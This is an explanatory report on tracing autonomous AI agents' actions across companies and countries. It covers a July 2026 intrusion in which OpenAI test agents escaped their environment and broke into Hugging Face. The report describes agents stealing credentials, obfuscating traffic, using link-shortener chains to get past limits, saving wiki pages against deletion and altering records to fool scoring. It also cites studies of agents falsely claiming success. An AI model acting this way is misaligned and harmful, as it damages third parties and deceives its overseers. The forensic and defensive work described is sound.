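# Tracking where an autonomous agent's actions take effect

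## The places and parties involved in one agent action

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited supervision. Companies use agents to write code, process documents, answer customers and arrange bookings. When an agent sends a payment or deletes a file, someone may later need to find out where the action came from. Attribution means linking an observed effect to the run of the software that produced it, the account behind that run, and the person or company behind the account. Attribution often crosses borders, because the person who gives the instruction, the computers that run the model and the system that changes can each be in a different country. The companies involved usually do not share records with each other.

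A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how surrounding software makes the model an agent by running it in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans again.

The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is the person or company that deploys the agent and holds the account it uses to call its model. The model provider runs that model and answers the calls. The affected party is whoever owns the system where the action takes effect, or whoever suffers the loss. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both user and operator.

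An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The agent's software reaches the model through one API and the outside world through others. A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside program, such as a search, a payment or a deletion. A session is a connected series of model calls that the provider records under one account. A cloud region is a named group of data centres in one area. Customers can choose the region where they run work or keep data, so a company's address is a poor guide to where its programs run.

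### A cancelled order

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A purchasing manager in Lisbon notices a duplicate order for connectors and tells an ordering agent to cancel it. A company in Dublin operates the agent. Its software sends her instruction and a list of available tools to the model provider. The provider's computers in Frankfurt run the model and return a request to look up the open orders. The operator's software passes this request to a tool server in Virginia, a program that another company runs to connect agents with ordering systems. The tool server queries the order database, which a parts supplier keeps in Singapore.

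Three orders come back. Two are the duplicates, both for a warehouse in Portugal. The third has the same part number and quantity, but a factory in Vietnam is waiting for it. The operator's software gives the list to the model in a second call, and the model picks the Vietnamese order. The cancellation goes to Virginia and on to Singapore, where the database accepts it. The manager gets a message that the duplicate is gone, and two weeks later the factory runs short of parts.

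This one action has at least five places:

- Lisbon, where the manager ordered it
- Frankfurt, where the model decided which order to cancel
- Virginia, the place from which the request reached the database
- Singapore, where the database executed the cancellation
- Vietnam, where the factory felt the effect

The list omits Dublin, the operator's address, because the operator's software may be running on rented computers in another country. The address still matters a great deal for finding someone to hold responsible. The place of decision is debatable. A machine in Frankfurt computed the order number, but one could equally say that the manager decided in Lisbon, or that the operator decided when it built an agent that cancels orders without asking for confirmation. Each of the five places could give a different state a reason to apply its law, and the rules on jurisdiction determine which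 reasons count.

### What each party can see

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, and the operator in the example may well use it to reach Virginia. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and developers now download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month. The AI application keeps a separate connection to each server, which may run on the same machine as the agent or on another continent. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines a tool as a function that the application can invoke, such as one that queries a database. The application first asks the server which tools it offers and shows their descriptions to the model. When the model picks one, the application sends the server the tool's name and the details it needs. In the example, these are the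 name of a cancellation tool and an order number. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July removed the protocol's session number, so the protocol no longer links one request to the next. The model provider's session is separate and continues as before. A request normally carries the name and version of the software that sent it, but the sender fills these in and they identify only a program, so they are weak evidence about a company or a person. The Model Context Protocol design principles also state that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. This protects the manager's privacy, but it also means that the company in Virginia receives the order number without the reason for the cancellation.

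The other parties have gaps of their own.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User, Lisbon | Her instruction and the agent's reply | The tool calls, unless the operator displays them |
| Operator, Dublin | The instruction, all model calls and answers, all tool calls and replies | The inside of the database; the shortage in Vietnam |
| Model provider, Frankfurt | The text, time, session and account of each model call | What the operator's software did with an answer, except where a later call reveals it |
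| Tool company, Virginia | The cancellation request, the login behind it, the database's reply | The conversation; the model provider |
| Supplier, Singapore | The cancelled order, the time, a login from Virginia | Lisbon, Dublin and Frankfurt |
| Factory, Vietnam | The missing parts | Every step before the shortage |

The operator can see more of the path than anyone else, and if it keeps good records it can reconstruct nearly all of it. But the factory does not know that an operator in Dublin is involved. It has to start with the supplier, which can point to the tool company, which may be able to match the login to the operator. Each of these companies must have kept the right record and be willing or legally required to hand it over. The operator may have deleted its records or have good reason to withhold them.

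*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes no help from the operator. People who encounter the agent from outside can observe its actions but not the model calls behind them. The model provider has those calls and the account they came from, but no record of the events that followed. Neither side can link the actions to the account alone. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had this problem in 2026, when an attacking agent's traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source.

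Official work has begun with an easier setting. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on agents inside enterprises, where one organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they reach. The project leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Viewed from Singapore, the agent in the example may look like one of these outside agents.

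### Five questions inside "who did it?"

Someone who asks "Who cancelled the order?" may want to know which execution cancelled it, which account that execution ran under, which legal person stands behind the account, what caused the mistake, or who is liable. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The execution is one of the sessions that the provider's computers were handling at the time. Finding it normally also identifies the account, here the Dublin operator's account with the model provider. The example also includes the account that the operator's software uses in Virginia and the one that the tool server uses in Singapore. These accounts may all be under different names. If the manager had lent the agent her own password for the ordering system, she could appear in the supplier's records as the person who cancelled the order. NIST's *Back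 to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, describes this kind of sharing as already common. It also warns that an API key, the secret string that gives a program access to a service, does not prove who is using it.

Linking an account to a legal person is a separate step, because several people may share the account or no record may link it to an owner. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity scheme for agents in China, requires a reliable path, subject to due process, from the agent's action to a definite person or company. On this view, observing what an agent does is useful but doesn't establish who is legally responsible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), a summary of a workshop in Washington, is looser and suggests that attribution by probability may become essential where many agents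 interact. The two positions are closer than they look, because civil courts often decide on probabilities and a probable operator is a good place to start an inquiry. But a court can order payment only from a definite person or company.

The cause is harder to establish, even with complete records. Researchers who study failed agent runs look for the decisive error, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines as a step whose correction would have rescued the run. If several steps qualify, they take the earliest. In the example, the model's choice of the wrong order meets this definition, and so does the lookup in Virginia if the list it returned left out the delivery addresses. Outside the run, the factory would also have had its parts if the operator had required a confirmation or the manager had given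 an order number. Taking the earliest error is a sensible convention for people repairing software, but it is not a basis for dividing blame between four parties.

Even under that convention, the step is difficult to find. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on transcripts of failed runs in which human experts had already marked the decisive step. The best model found it in 52% of the shorter transcripts, which average nine steps, and in 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. Models did better at naming the agent at fault, with best scores of 67% and 82%. Liao and colleagues built a method for the task using the older model GPT-4o, and it found the step in 50% and 33% of the transcripts. Newer models may improve on this. Some failures have no single decisive step. Reid and colleagues recount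 an experiment in mid-2025 in which one agent invented a contact list of 93 people and another, when asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, which would not have happened without both the invention and the empty file.

The law can hold a party liable even if it made no error, for instance by making a company answer for whatever its agent does. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop thought that builders, integrators, platforms and users should share responsibility, since each shapes what an agent does. They also noted that negligence law relies on ideas such as foreseeability, which are hard to apply when human intent is only one factor among many. They saw value in assigning responsibility for each stage in advance. If the law did so, the factory could have a claim against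 the operator without first proving which step went wrong, though it would still have to find the operator.

### How agents differ from ordinary programs, and from people

A conventional program for removing duplicate orders would have a rule to cancel the later of two orders for the same part, quantity and address. An investigator could read the rule and know in advance which services the program contacts. An agent works out its steps during the run, so an investigator cannot tell from its code why it chose the Vietnamese order, and only a record made at the time can show which services it used. The difference is one of degree. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) separates systems in which the model directs the order of steps from workflows in which developers fix the order and the model fills in some of the steps. Most of the company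 deployments behind that paper were workflows, whose paths should be easier to trace.

Agents can also start other agents. Coding products already create temporary agents for parts of a task, although Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose. A temporary agent may exist for a few minutes without a name of its own, and it can keep running after the agent that created it has stopped. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses an outside developer's add-on, which calls an external service. The log records the second agent's call but nothing about the first agent or the choice of add-on. Each additional service is another place where such information can go unrecorded, so the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency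 in the Internet Ecosystem* recommends recording how authority passed through the system as well as what each part did.

Much of the difficulty, however, predates agents. If a clerk in Dublin had cancelled the wrong order through the same tool server, the supplier would have seen the same login from Virginia and faced the same puzzle. Chocron and colleagues note that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, because they act through the same accounts and networks and leave much the same traces. One difference is that an investigator can question the clerk afterwards, but must rely mostly on the record once an agent's run is over.

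Chocron and colleagues also accept that existing methods, which combine company records, payment trails and legal orders, are good enough for a single incident. They worry about the number of incidents, since each one needs its own investigation across several organisations. Their evidence is indirect. Reports of software vulnerabilities rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, faster than NIST could process them, and the research firm Gartner expected agents in 40% of business applications by the end of 2026, up from under 5% a year earlier. Neither figure measures how often attempts to trace an agent fail, so the overload they fear is plausible but still a forecast.

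## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Both companies later published their findings, so a reader can follow the trace from both ends. OpenAI was user, operator and model provider at once, so it had all the records that three parties hold between them in the example of the cancelled order. Even so, it didn't learn that the agents had been at Hugging Face until a week after their last action there.

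### From the break-in to the announcement

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of test problems that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they used outside services as a base from 9 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected them through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate warning signs from ordinary traffic, and shut them out. It made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish, but the company did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), but both suggestions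 turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, according to the technical report, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. Either way, the two companies were in touch about the incident for several days before they knew that OpenAI had caused it.

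On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual API calls inside the company's research systems. Staff traced the calls to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the tests within six hours. They had no reason yet to suspect a link to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July, and the agents' separate attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, this alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have found the connection much later or not at all.

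The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Both companies now had reason to think they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were probing the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server. They repaired the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had therefore linked misbehaviour to a particular set of runs well before the break-in, but it did not know that the agents would reach, or later had reached, anyone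 outside the company. It has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Three links between two investigations

Both investigations led to the same outside storage account. OpenAI found that an earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file stored publicly with a company that the technical report calls Organization 1. The file led to a single account there, which belonged to an ordinary user whose login had leaked into a public archive. From 9 to 13 July, the agents kept stolen credentials and attack code in that account.

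The credentials were the first link the companies found. On their own, they prove only that whoever filled the storage account held secrets that Hugging Face was already treating as stolen. They don't prove a break-in, since secrets can be passed along to others. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. Hugging Face was also replacing some secrets as a precaution, so a replaced credential was not always a stolen one. OpenAI therefore says only that the match made a shared incident possible.

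Hugging Face then reported finding the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The server held software packages for OpenAI's research, and the agents had been relaying their internet requests through it. Unlike a leaked password, a server name points to a company. But an attacker can write any name into a command, and a genuine name may belong to another victim. An outside intruder who had taken over OpenAI's server would have left the same trace. The name alone was a good reason to ask OpenAI what its server was doing, but it did not establish that OpenAI was the source of the intrusion.

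Hugging Face had also come across the same Organization 1 account, which shows that both sets of activity passed through it at roughly the same time. But the login was openly available, so two unrelated attackers could have used the account.

The three pieces of evidence are much stronger together, because a coincidence would have to explain all of them. They are not fully independent, though. The credentials came from the shared account, so one stranger with access to it could explain both. The server name had a different origin and did the most to rule out such a stranger. OpenAI's own record of its test runs finally tied the account to particular executions. Hugging Face could not see that record, so it could trace the intrusion only as far as a storage account with a leaked password.

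The full investigation produced firmer evidence than any of the three links. According to OpenAI's published timeline, the agents took a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account and downloaded it into OpenAI's test environment on 12 July. A leaked password or a borrowed name would not easily explain why stolen data was on OpenAI's own machines.

The intrusion was traced to one company, OpenAI, but to many executions of its agents rather than one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 700 agents that took part, out of 1,200 that had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the work.

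### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had to know which credentials the attacker had touched before it could recognise them in someone else's files. To find out, it reconstructed the attacker's actions. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which the company published on 27 July, covers 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July.

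Much of the material came from a sandbox outside Hugging Face, a closed-off environment for running code that the agents had used as the base for the whole campaign. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. Its staff matched the entries to commands and to answers submitted in the test, and then to the company's own platform logs. Without the recovered logs, there would be little record of the early part of the campaign. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* place 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems.

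The agents had also made their traffic hard to read by splitting messages into pieces, scrambling them with a key and compressing them. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found once it had reproduced the key. The company had recorded the traffic all along but had been unable to read it. Several of its security tools had also raised warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time.

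There were too many actions for any team to review by hand, so Hugging Face turned to AI models. It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' APIs. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required sending the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says such work would usually take days. An affected party without the hardware or skill to do the same could have had full logs but no practical way to analyse them.

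The two companies' timelines differ in some details. The first command Hugging Face recovered that ran with full control of the outside sandbox dates from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI lists its first confirmed case at 11:34, over seven hours later. Perhaps each company counted only what its own records could confirm. The difference does not affect who was responsible, but it would matter in a dispute over which event came first.

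### The workload on Modal

The outside sandbox ran on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had set up an interface that let anyone on the internet run code, and that the agents had used it. He said Modal's own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI says the same in its technical report.

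An investigator who followed the traffic back from Hugging Face would therefore have reached Modal and then a Modal customer, neither of which had started the intrusion. The customer had been careless but was also a victim. To trace the intrusion further, the investigator would have needed what the agents left behind on the machine itself.

The customer's name is still not public. The workload was labeled CyberGym, the name of an older security benchmark by the Berkeley researchers who also developed ExploitGym. One of them, Jingxuan He, told Bloomberg News that he did not know who was behind the workload and that whoever set it up had done so insecurely. Modal presumably knows who pays for the account, but the customer chose the label, which wrongly suggested that the workload belonged to the Berkeley researchers.

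On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected its account of whose sandbox was involved. The first version, passages of which skybrian copied into a forum post, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, placed the sandbox on a third-party provider's infrastructure and did not mention a customer. The corrected version, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) on Bruce Schneier's security blog, attributes the sandbox to a user of the provider and makes clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running OpenAI's test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that an unknown third party had deployed the workload, with an entry point that the published CyberGym software does not have.

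In the same correction, Hugging Face softened a statement about what the agents took. It had written that five datasets contained the test's solutions, but now says only that their names and files suggest a connection. Neither change affects the finding about OpenAI. But for three days, Hugging Face's report could have led readers to blame a cloud company or a group of academics, even though Hugging Face had prepared it carefully and with OpenAI's help.

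### What outsiders found in September

The agents also left traces in public, which nobody outside the two companies examined closely until September. That work began after three people from a start-up called Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched public tools that scan web links for signs of this, as they explain in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which they published with five co-authors.

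They found a dozen links from a link-shortening service. Each led to a page with a fragment of encoded text and the number of the next link in the chain. Joined together, the fragments made a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. A second chain referred to the OpenAI server whose name Hugging Face had found in July. The group then checked millions of addresses to collect the service's links from the period of the attack, and wrote software to follow the chains. In two weeks they decoded over 80,000 pieces of attack code. The agents had created almost a million links because at first they could open web pages but not send data, and chains of links let them get around this limit.

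The group told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI three days later. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched items from its own investigation and that it had already cancelled the credentials in the code. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about this list of links, which had been open to anyone for more than two months. However, it regarded the contents as duplicates of code it already had.

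This find is the best outside support for the companies' account, because the group worked from public material and didn't need either company's logs. The work was also easier than tracing an unknown attacker. By September it was publicly known that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the group could recognise the two names in the links. In early July, someone reading the same links would have seen an attack on Hugging Face and a mention of an OpenAI server, but could not have told whether OpenAI was the attacker or a victim. Anyone can create a short link, so the find is reliable because it matches Hugging Face's private evidence. Other researchers can check only part of it, as the group removed credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems from the published files.

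### Who noticed first in other cases

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own security monitoring. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which could give the impression that OpenAI noticed first. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's systems, but by then Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion on its side and published a notice about it.

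Agents from OpenAI's research also wrote pages on a German wiki, where they left information for one another. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the wiki's administrator deleted these pages in alphabetical order, and that one agent created a backup page starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. An agent's note about the deletions dates from 19 June, so the administrator had noticed the pages by then. The pages alone would not have been enough to identify the company behind the agents, and an administrator who sees only unwanted pages has little reason to look for one.

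OpenAI first found other cases in its own records. After July, it reviewed its past training and test runs, working backwards month by month. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that it had notified dozens of outside parties by late September. The review also found 53 instances in which agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. The owner of such a site would probably not have noticed one more image among all the others. OpenAI told ITPro that it was starting with the cases that had harmed third parties most (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*), so the owners of lightly affected sites may wait longest to hear.

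A testing company can also hold the records that explain an incident. Irregular, which tests models for security risks, gave an OpenAI model a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web domain. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into the real site. OpenAI's notice on third-party cyber evaluations relies on Irregular's investigation for its account of what the model did there. That reliance does not show who first reported the break-in.

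Anthropic, Meta and Google had broadly similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covered four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. An operator's confirmation alone doesn't show whether the operator or the affected party noticed the incident first, or from which records. OpenAI, for example, confirmed the Hugging Face intrusion five days after Hugging Face had made it public.

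### How far one case goes

The Hugging Face case matches Chocron and colleagues' description of records split between two sides. Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions but didn't know who the operator was, while OpenAI had records of the runs but didn't know of a victim. Once the companies compared specific items, they made the connection within a day, which suggests that most of the delay came from finding each other, not from the analysis. They found each other partly by luck, through an unrelated alert and a set of credentials that the agents had left where OpenAI could read them.

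We can't tell from one success how often tracing fails, because cases like this become public when somebody solves them, and a company that never learns what its agents did has nothing to announce. Tracing was also easier here because OpenAI did not have to search many customers' accounts, as a model provider would if a stranger had run the agents. Searching a provider's logs for planted signals is meant for that harder situation. If an attacker ran an open-weight model on rented machines, there would be no provider's logs to search.

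These agents also weren't trying very hard to hide from people, whereas a criminal group would have had human investigators in mind from the start. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents put a lot of effort into altering records of their own actions, mainly to convince the test's automatic scoring system that they had solved the problems fairly. OpenAI saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors finally received.

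The account of how the intrusion was traced to OpenAI comes largely from the two companies. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings, but METR (2026) left OpenAI's investigation process outside the scope of its independent review. The companies' versions agree on the main points, and neither company had an obvious interest in falsely blaming OpenAI. They were also on good terms. Schneier thought the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. In that case, criminal and civil liability would have depended on evidence held abroad, and Hugging Face could not have counted on the other company to call about its stolen credentials.

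## Activity logs and traces

Hugging Face could reconstruct the events of the July intrusion because it recovered some of the agents' logs and matched them with its own. A log is a list of timestamped entries that a program writes as it runs. Tracing an agent's action from a log requires knowing which steps the log leaves out and how to match its entries with those in another company's logs.

### What a full log contains

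A full log of one action starts with the request, including who made it, when, through which account and in what words. It then records the model's name and everything the operator's software sent to the model, including earlier messages and the list of tools. The model's answer names a tool and its arguments, which are the details the tool needs, such as an order number. If a person has to approve the action, the log should include the exact question that person saw, because a manager who approves the cancellation of order 7743 may not know where the order was going. The log ends with the tool's response and the change in the outside system, though that change usually appears only in the outside company's log.

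In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected logs of roughly this kind for research on failed runs. For every step, they recorded the step number, the agent's name, its complete input, its output and, where available, the raw exchange with any tool. They also kept the agents' instructions, tool lists and program code. Without the tool list, an investigator can't tell whether an agent ignored a safer tool or never had one.

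### Success messages and actual effects

When a tool returns "success", the operator's log records that reply, but the effect happens in another system and may not match it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separates the response channel (what the agent sees) from the effect channel (what happened on the server). A connection can time out after the server has made a payment, so the log shows an error, and an agent that tries again pays twice. The duplicate connector order could have started this way. A tool may also report success after carrying out only part of an action, and a check made straight afterwards may read an old copy of the data.

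Their remedy is software that checks the outside system before any retry and gives each action a fixed label, so that the server can recognise a repeat. In simulated runs, this significantly reduced duplicate actions, and tasks succeeded at about the same rate. The check would also help an investigator because it logs a separate observation of the effect.

An action can also succeed on the wrong target. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of an agent that replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file after the file has shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines but returns a success status. The cancelled order is the same kind of failure, and every response in that case also indicated success. The lookup before the cancellation may have been faulty too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers responses that have a success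 status but do not answer the request, and that contain nothing to show they are wrong.

The agent's own closing message is even weaker evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models and found that 1,730 of the runs had failed. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something that had not happened. One agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. In a separate set of 1,879 failed runs by older models, agents reported success in 76%. Other AI models that read the customer-service transcripts were poor at spotting the false claims, with a best score of 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

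Broken tools can also make an agent's log unreliable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a deliberate tool fault ended with a confident, invented result. An investigator who reads "duplicate cancelled" in an agent's log should look for a matching entry in the supplier's database before relying on the log.

### How a trace joins the entries

A trace is a set of log entries that share an ID. Each entry records one timed step, called a span, and includes the span's own ID and the ID of its parent, the step that caused it. An investigator can use the parent IDs to put the steps in order even if they come from different machines.

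The number has to travel with the work. W3C, the body that sets many web standards, has published a standard called Trace Context for this purpose. A program that sends a request adds a header, a line of information ahead of the request's content, which looks like this:

`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the format version. The 32-character trace number follows, then the sender's 16-character step number. The last two digits hold flags, such as whether the sender recorded the step. The receiver keeps the trace number and stores the sender's step number as the parent of its own step. If it sends a request to a third service, it replaces the sender's step number with its own.

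*Trace Context Level 3*, a draft of the standard's next version, recommends random trace numbers, partly for privacy. A company that receives one learns nothing from the number itself about the manager in Lisbon or who sent the request. A dishonest sender can also copy or invent a number.

OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does, sets out what an entry should contain, which Trace Context doesn't cover. Its conventions are meant to give different products the same field names for AI agents. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every entry for an agent's run to give the type of operation and the model provider. The entry must also give the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation's identifier and the requested model, where these are available. Recommended fields include the identifier of the model's response. If the provider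 keeps the same identifier, it can find the call in its own records without searching by time or text. The provider field is less reliable, because several companies offer the same interface and the software may name the wrong one.

The log includes instructions and messages only if the operator switches them on, so by default it shows that an agent called a model but not what the manager asked for. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reported in November that the conventions now cover agent workflows and MCP but still have the status "Development". Existing recording software should keep using its old version of the conventions by default, so two companies' logs may use different names for the same field.

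### The log of the cancelled order

The table combines what three companies might have recorded about the order in Singapore. Short step numbers replace the 16-character ones.

| Time (UTC) | Step | Parent | Kept by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02.1 | 1 | none | Operator | Request from the manager's account to cancel the duplicate connector order |
| 09:14:02.4 | 2 | 1 | Operator | Model call; model requests `find_orders`, status open |
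| 09:14:04.0 | 3 | 1 | Operator | Tool call `find_orders`; success, three orders |
| 09:14:04.2 | 4 | 3 | Tool company | Query to order database; success, three orders |
| 09:14:05.1 | 5 | 1 | Operator | Model call; model requests `cancel_order`, order 7743 |
| 09:14:07.3 | 6 | 1 | Operator | Approval check; none required |
| 09:14:07.4 | 7 | 1 | Operator | Tool call `cancel_order`, order 7743; success |
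| 09:14:07.6 | 8 | 7 | Tool company | Cancellation sent to order database; accepted |
| 09:14:05.9 | none | none | Supplier | Order 7743 changed from open to cancelled; login from Virginia |
| 09:14:08.2 | 9 | 1 | Operator | Model call; reply to the manager that the duplicate is gone |

Someone at the operator who knows the order number can start at step 7. Its parent is step 1, so it is part of the manager's request. Step 5 shows that the model picked order 7743 after the lookup. They can tell whether the model or the lookup was at fault only from the full input of step 5, which shows whether the list included the delivery addresses.

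The search is harder when it starts in Singapore. The supplier has an order number and a login, which lead to step 8 at the tool company. The parent of step 8 is step 7, which the tool company has no entry for, so it has to find the operator through the login that the operator used in Virginia. The operator can then use the trace number to go straight to the right run. The trace number saves a lot of searching inside a company, but only after someone has identified the company.

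### Where a trace breaks

The supplier's entry has no trace number because its database ignored the header. If any service on the path doesn't pass the number on, the trace no longer connects the later entries to the earlier ones. In this case, the order number can be used to match the supplier's entry instead, since an order is normally cancelled only once. A payment of €20 on a busy day would be much harder to match.

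The supplier's clock is also slow, so its log puts the cancellation 1.7 seconds before the tool company sent it. Parent numbers would give the right order despite the clocks, but this entry has no parent number. An investigator who sorted the entries by time would place the cancellation right after the second model call began, before the operator's software had called the tool. The error is easy to spot in a log of ten entries, but not when hundreds of agents are working at once.

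Sub-agents break traces in a similar way. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system for monitoring company computers in which five agents each write their own log. The agents don't pass the trace number to each other, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. This happened even within a single system whose developers wanted to trace it. The break is fairly simple to repair. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can put the trace number into the messages between agents and restore it on arrival, though both sides have to use such a tool.

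Other actions never reach the agent's log. The framework, the software that runs the agent's loop, records the tool calls that pass through it. If the tool is a shell, a program that runs typed commands, the framework may record the command that starts a script but not the programs the script starts or the services it contacts. If the agent works through a web browser, the framework may record a click at some point on a page, while the website handles it as an ordinary visit. In both cases, the trace can look complete because nothing in it marks the missing steps.

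### What MCP provides

The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) standardized the names under which a request carries its trace number. Several products were already passing trace numbers along. A trace can now follow a tool call from the agent's application through the tool server to whatever that server calls, provided the companies in between record the number and pass it on.

The protocol also had a logging feature, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as log messages sent from the server to the client. The July release deprecated it, so new software should not use it, but it will keep working for at least twelve months. The replacements are OpenTelemetry or, when the server runs on the same machine, local error output. The feature was never a full audit log because it carried only what a server sent. Under MCP, each company now decides what to record and how long to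 keep it.

In a September analysis, *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe credits MCP with better access control but criticises its lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is fair on logging but a little harsh on tracing, given the agreed names for tracing.

Some other changes in the release affect what a log can show. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the tool's name now travels in a header, so a gateway between the companies can record it without opening the request, but the order number stays in the content. If a tool needs confirmation, the server returns a question and the client sends the call again with the answer. A server may ask only while it is handling a request, so each approval belongs to a call that the operator can log.

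Logs are harder to interpret when a connection breaks. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a client that loses a response must resend the request with a new request number. If the connection to Virginia had failed just after the cancellation, the tool company's log could show two cancellation requests with different numbers. An investigator would need the trace number or the order number to see that the agent had made only one decision.

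### Logging beneath the agent framework

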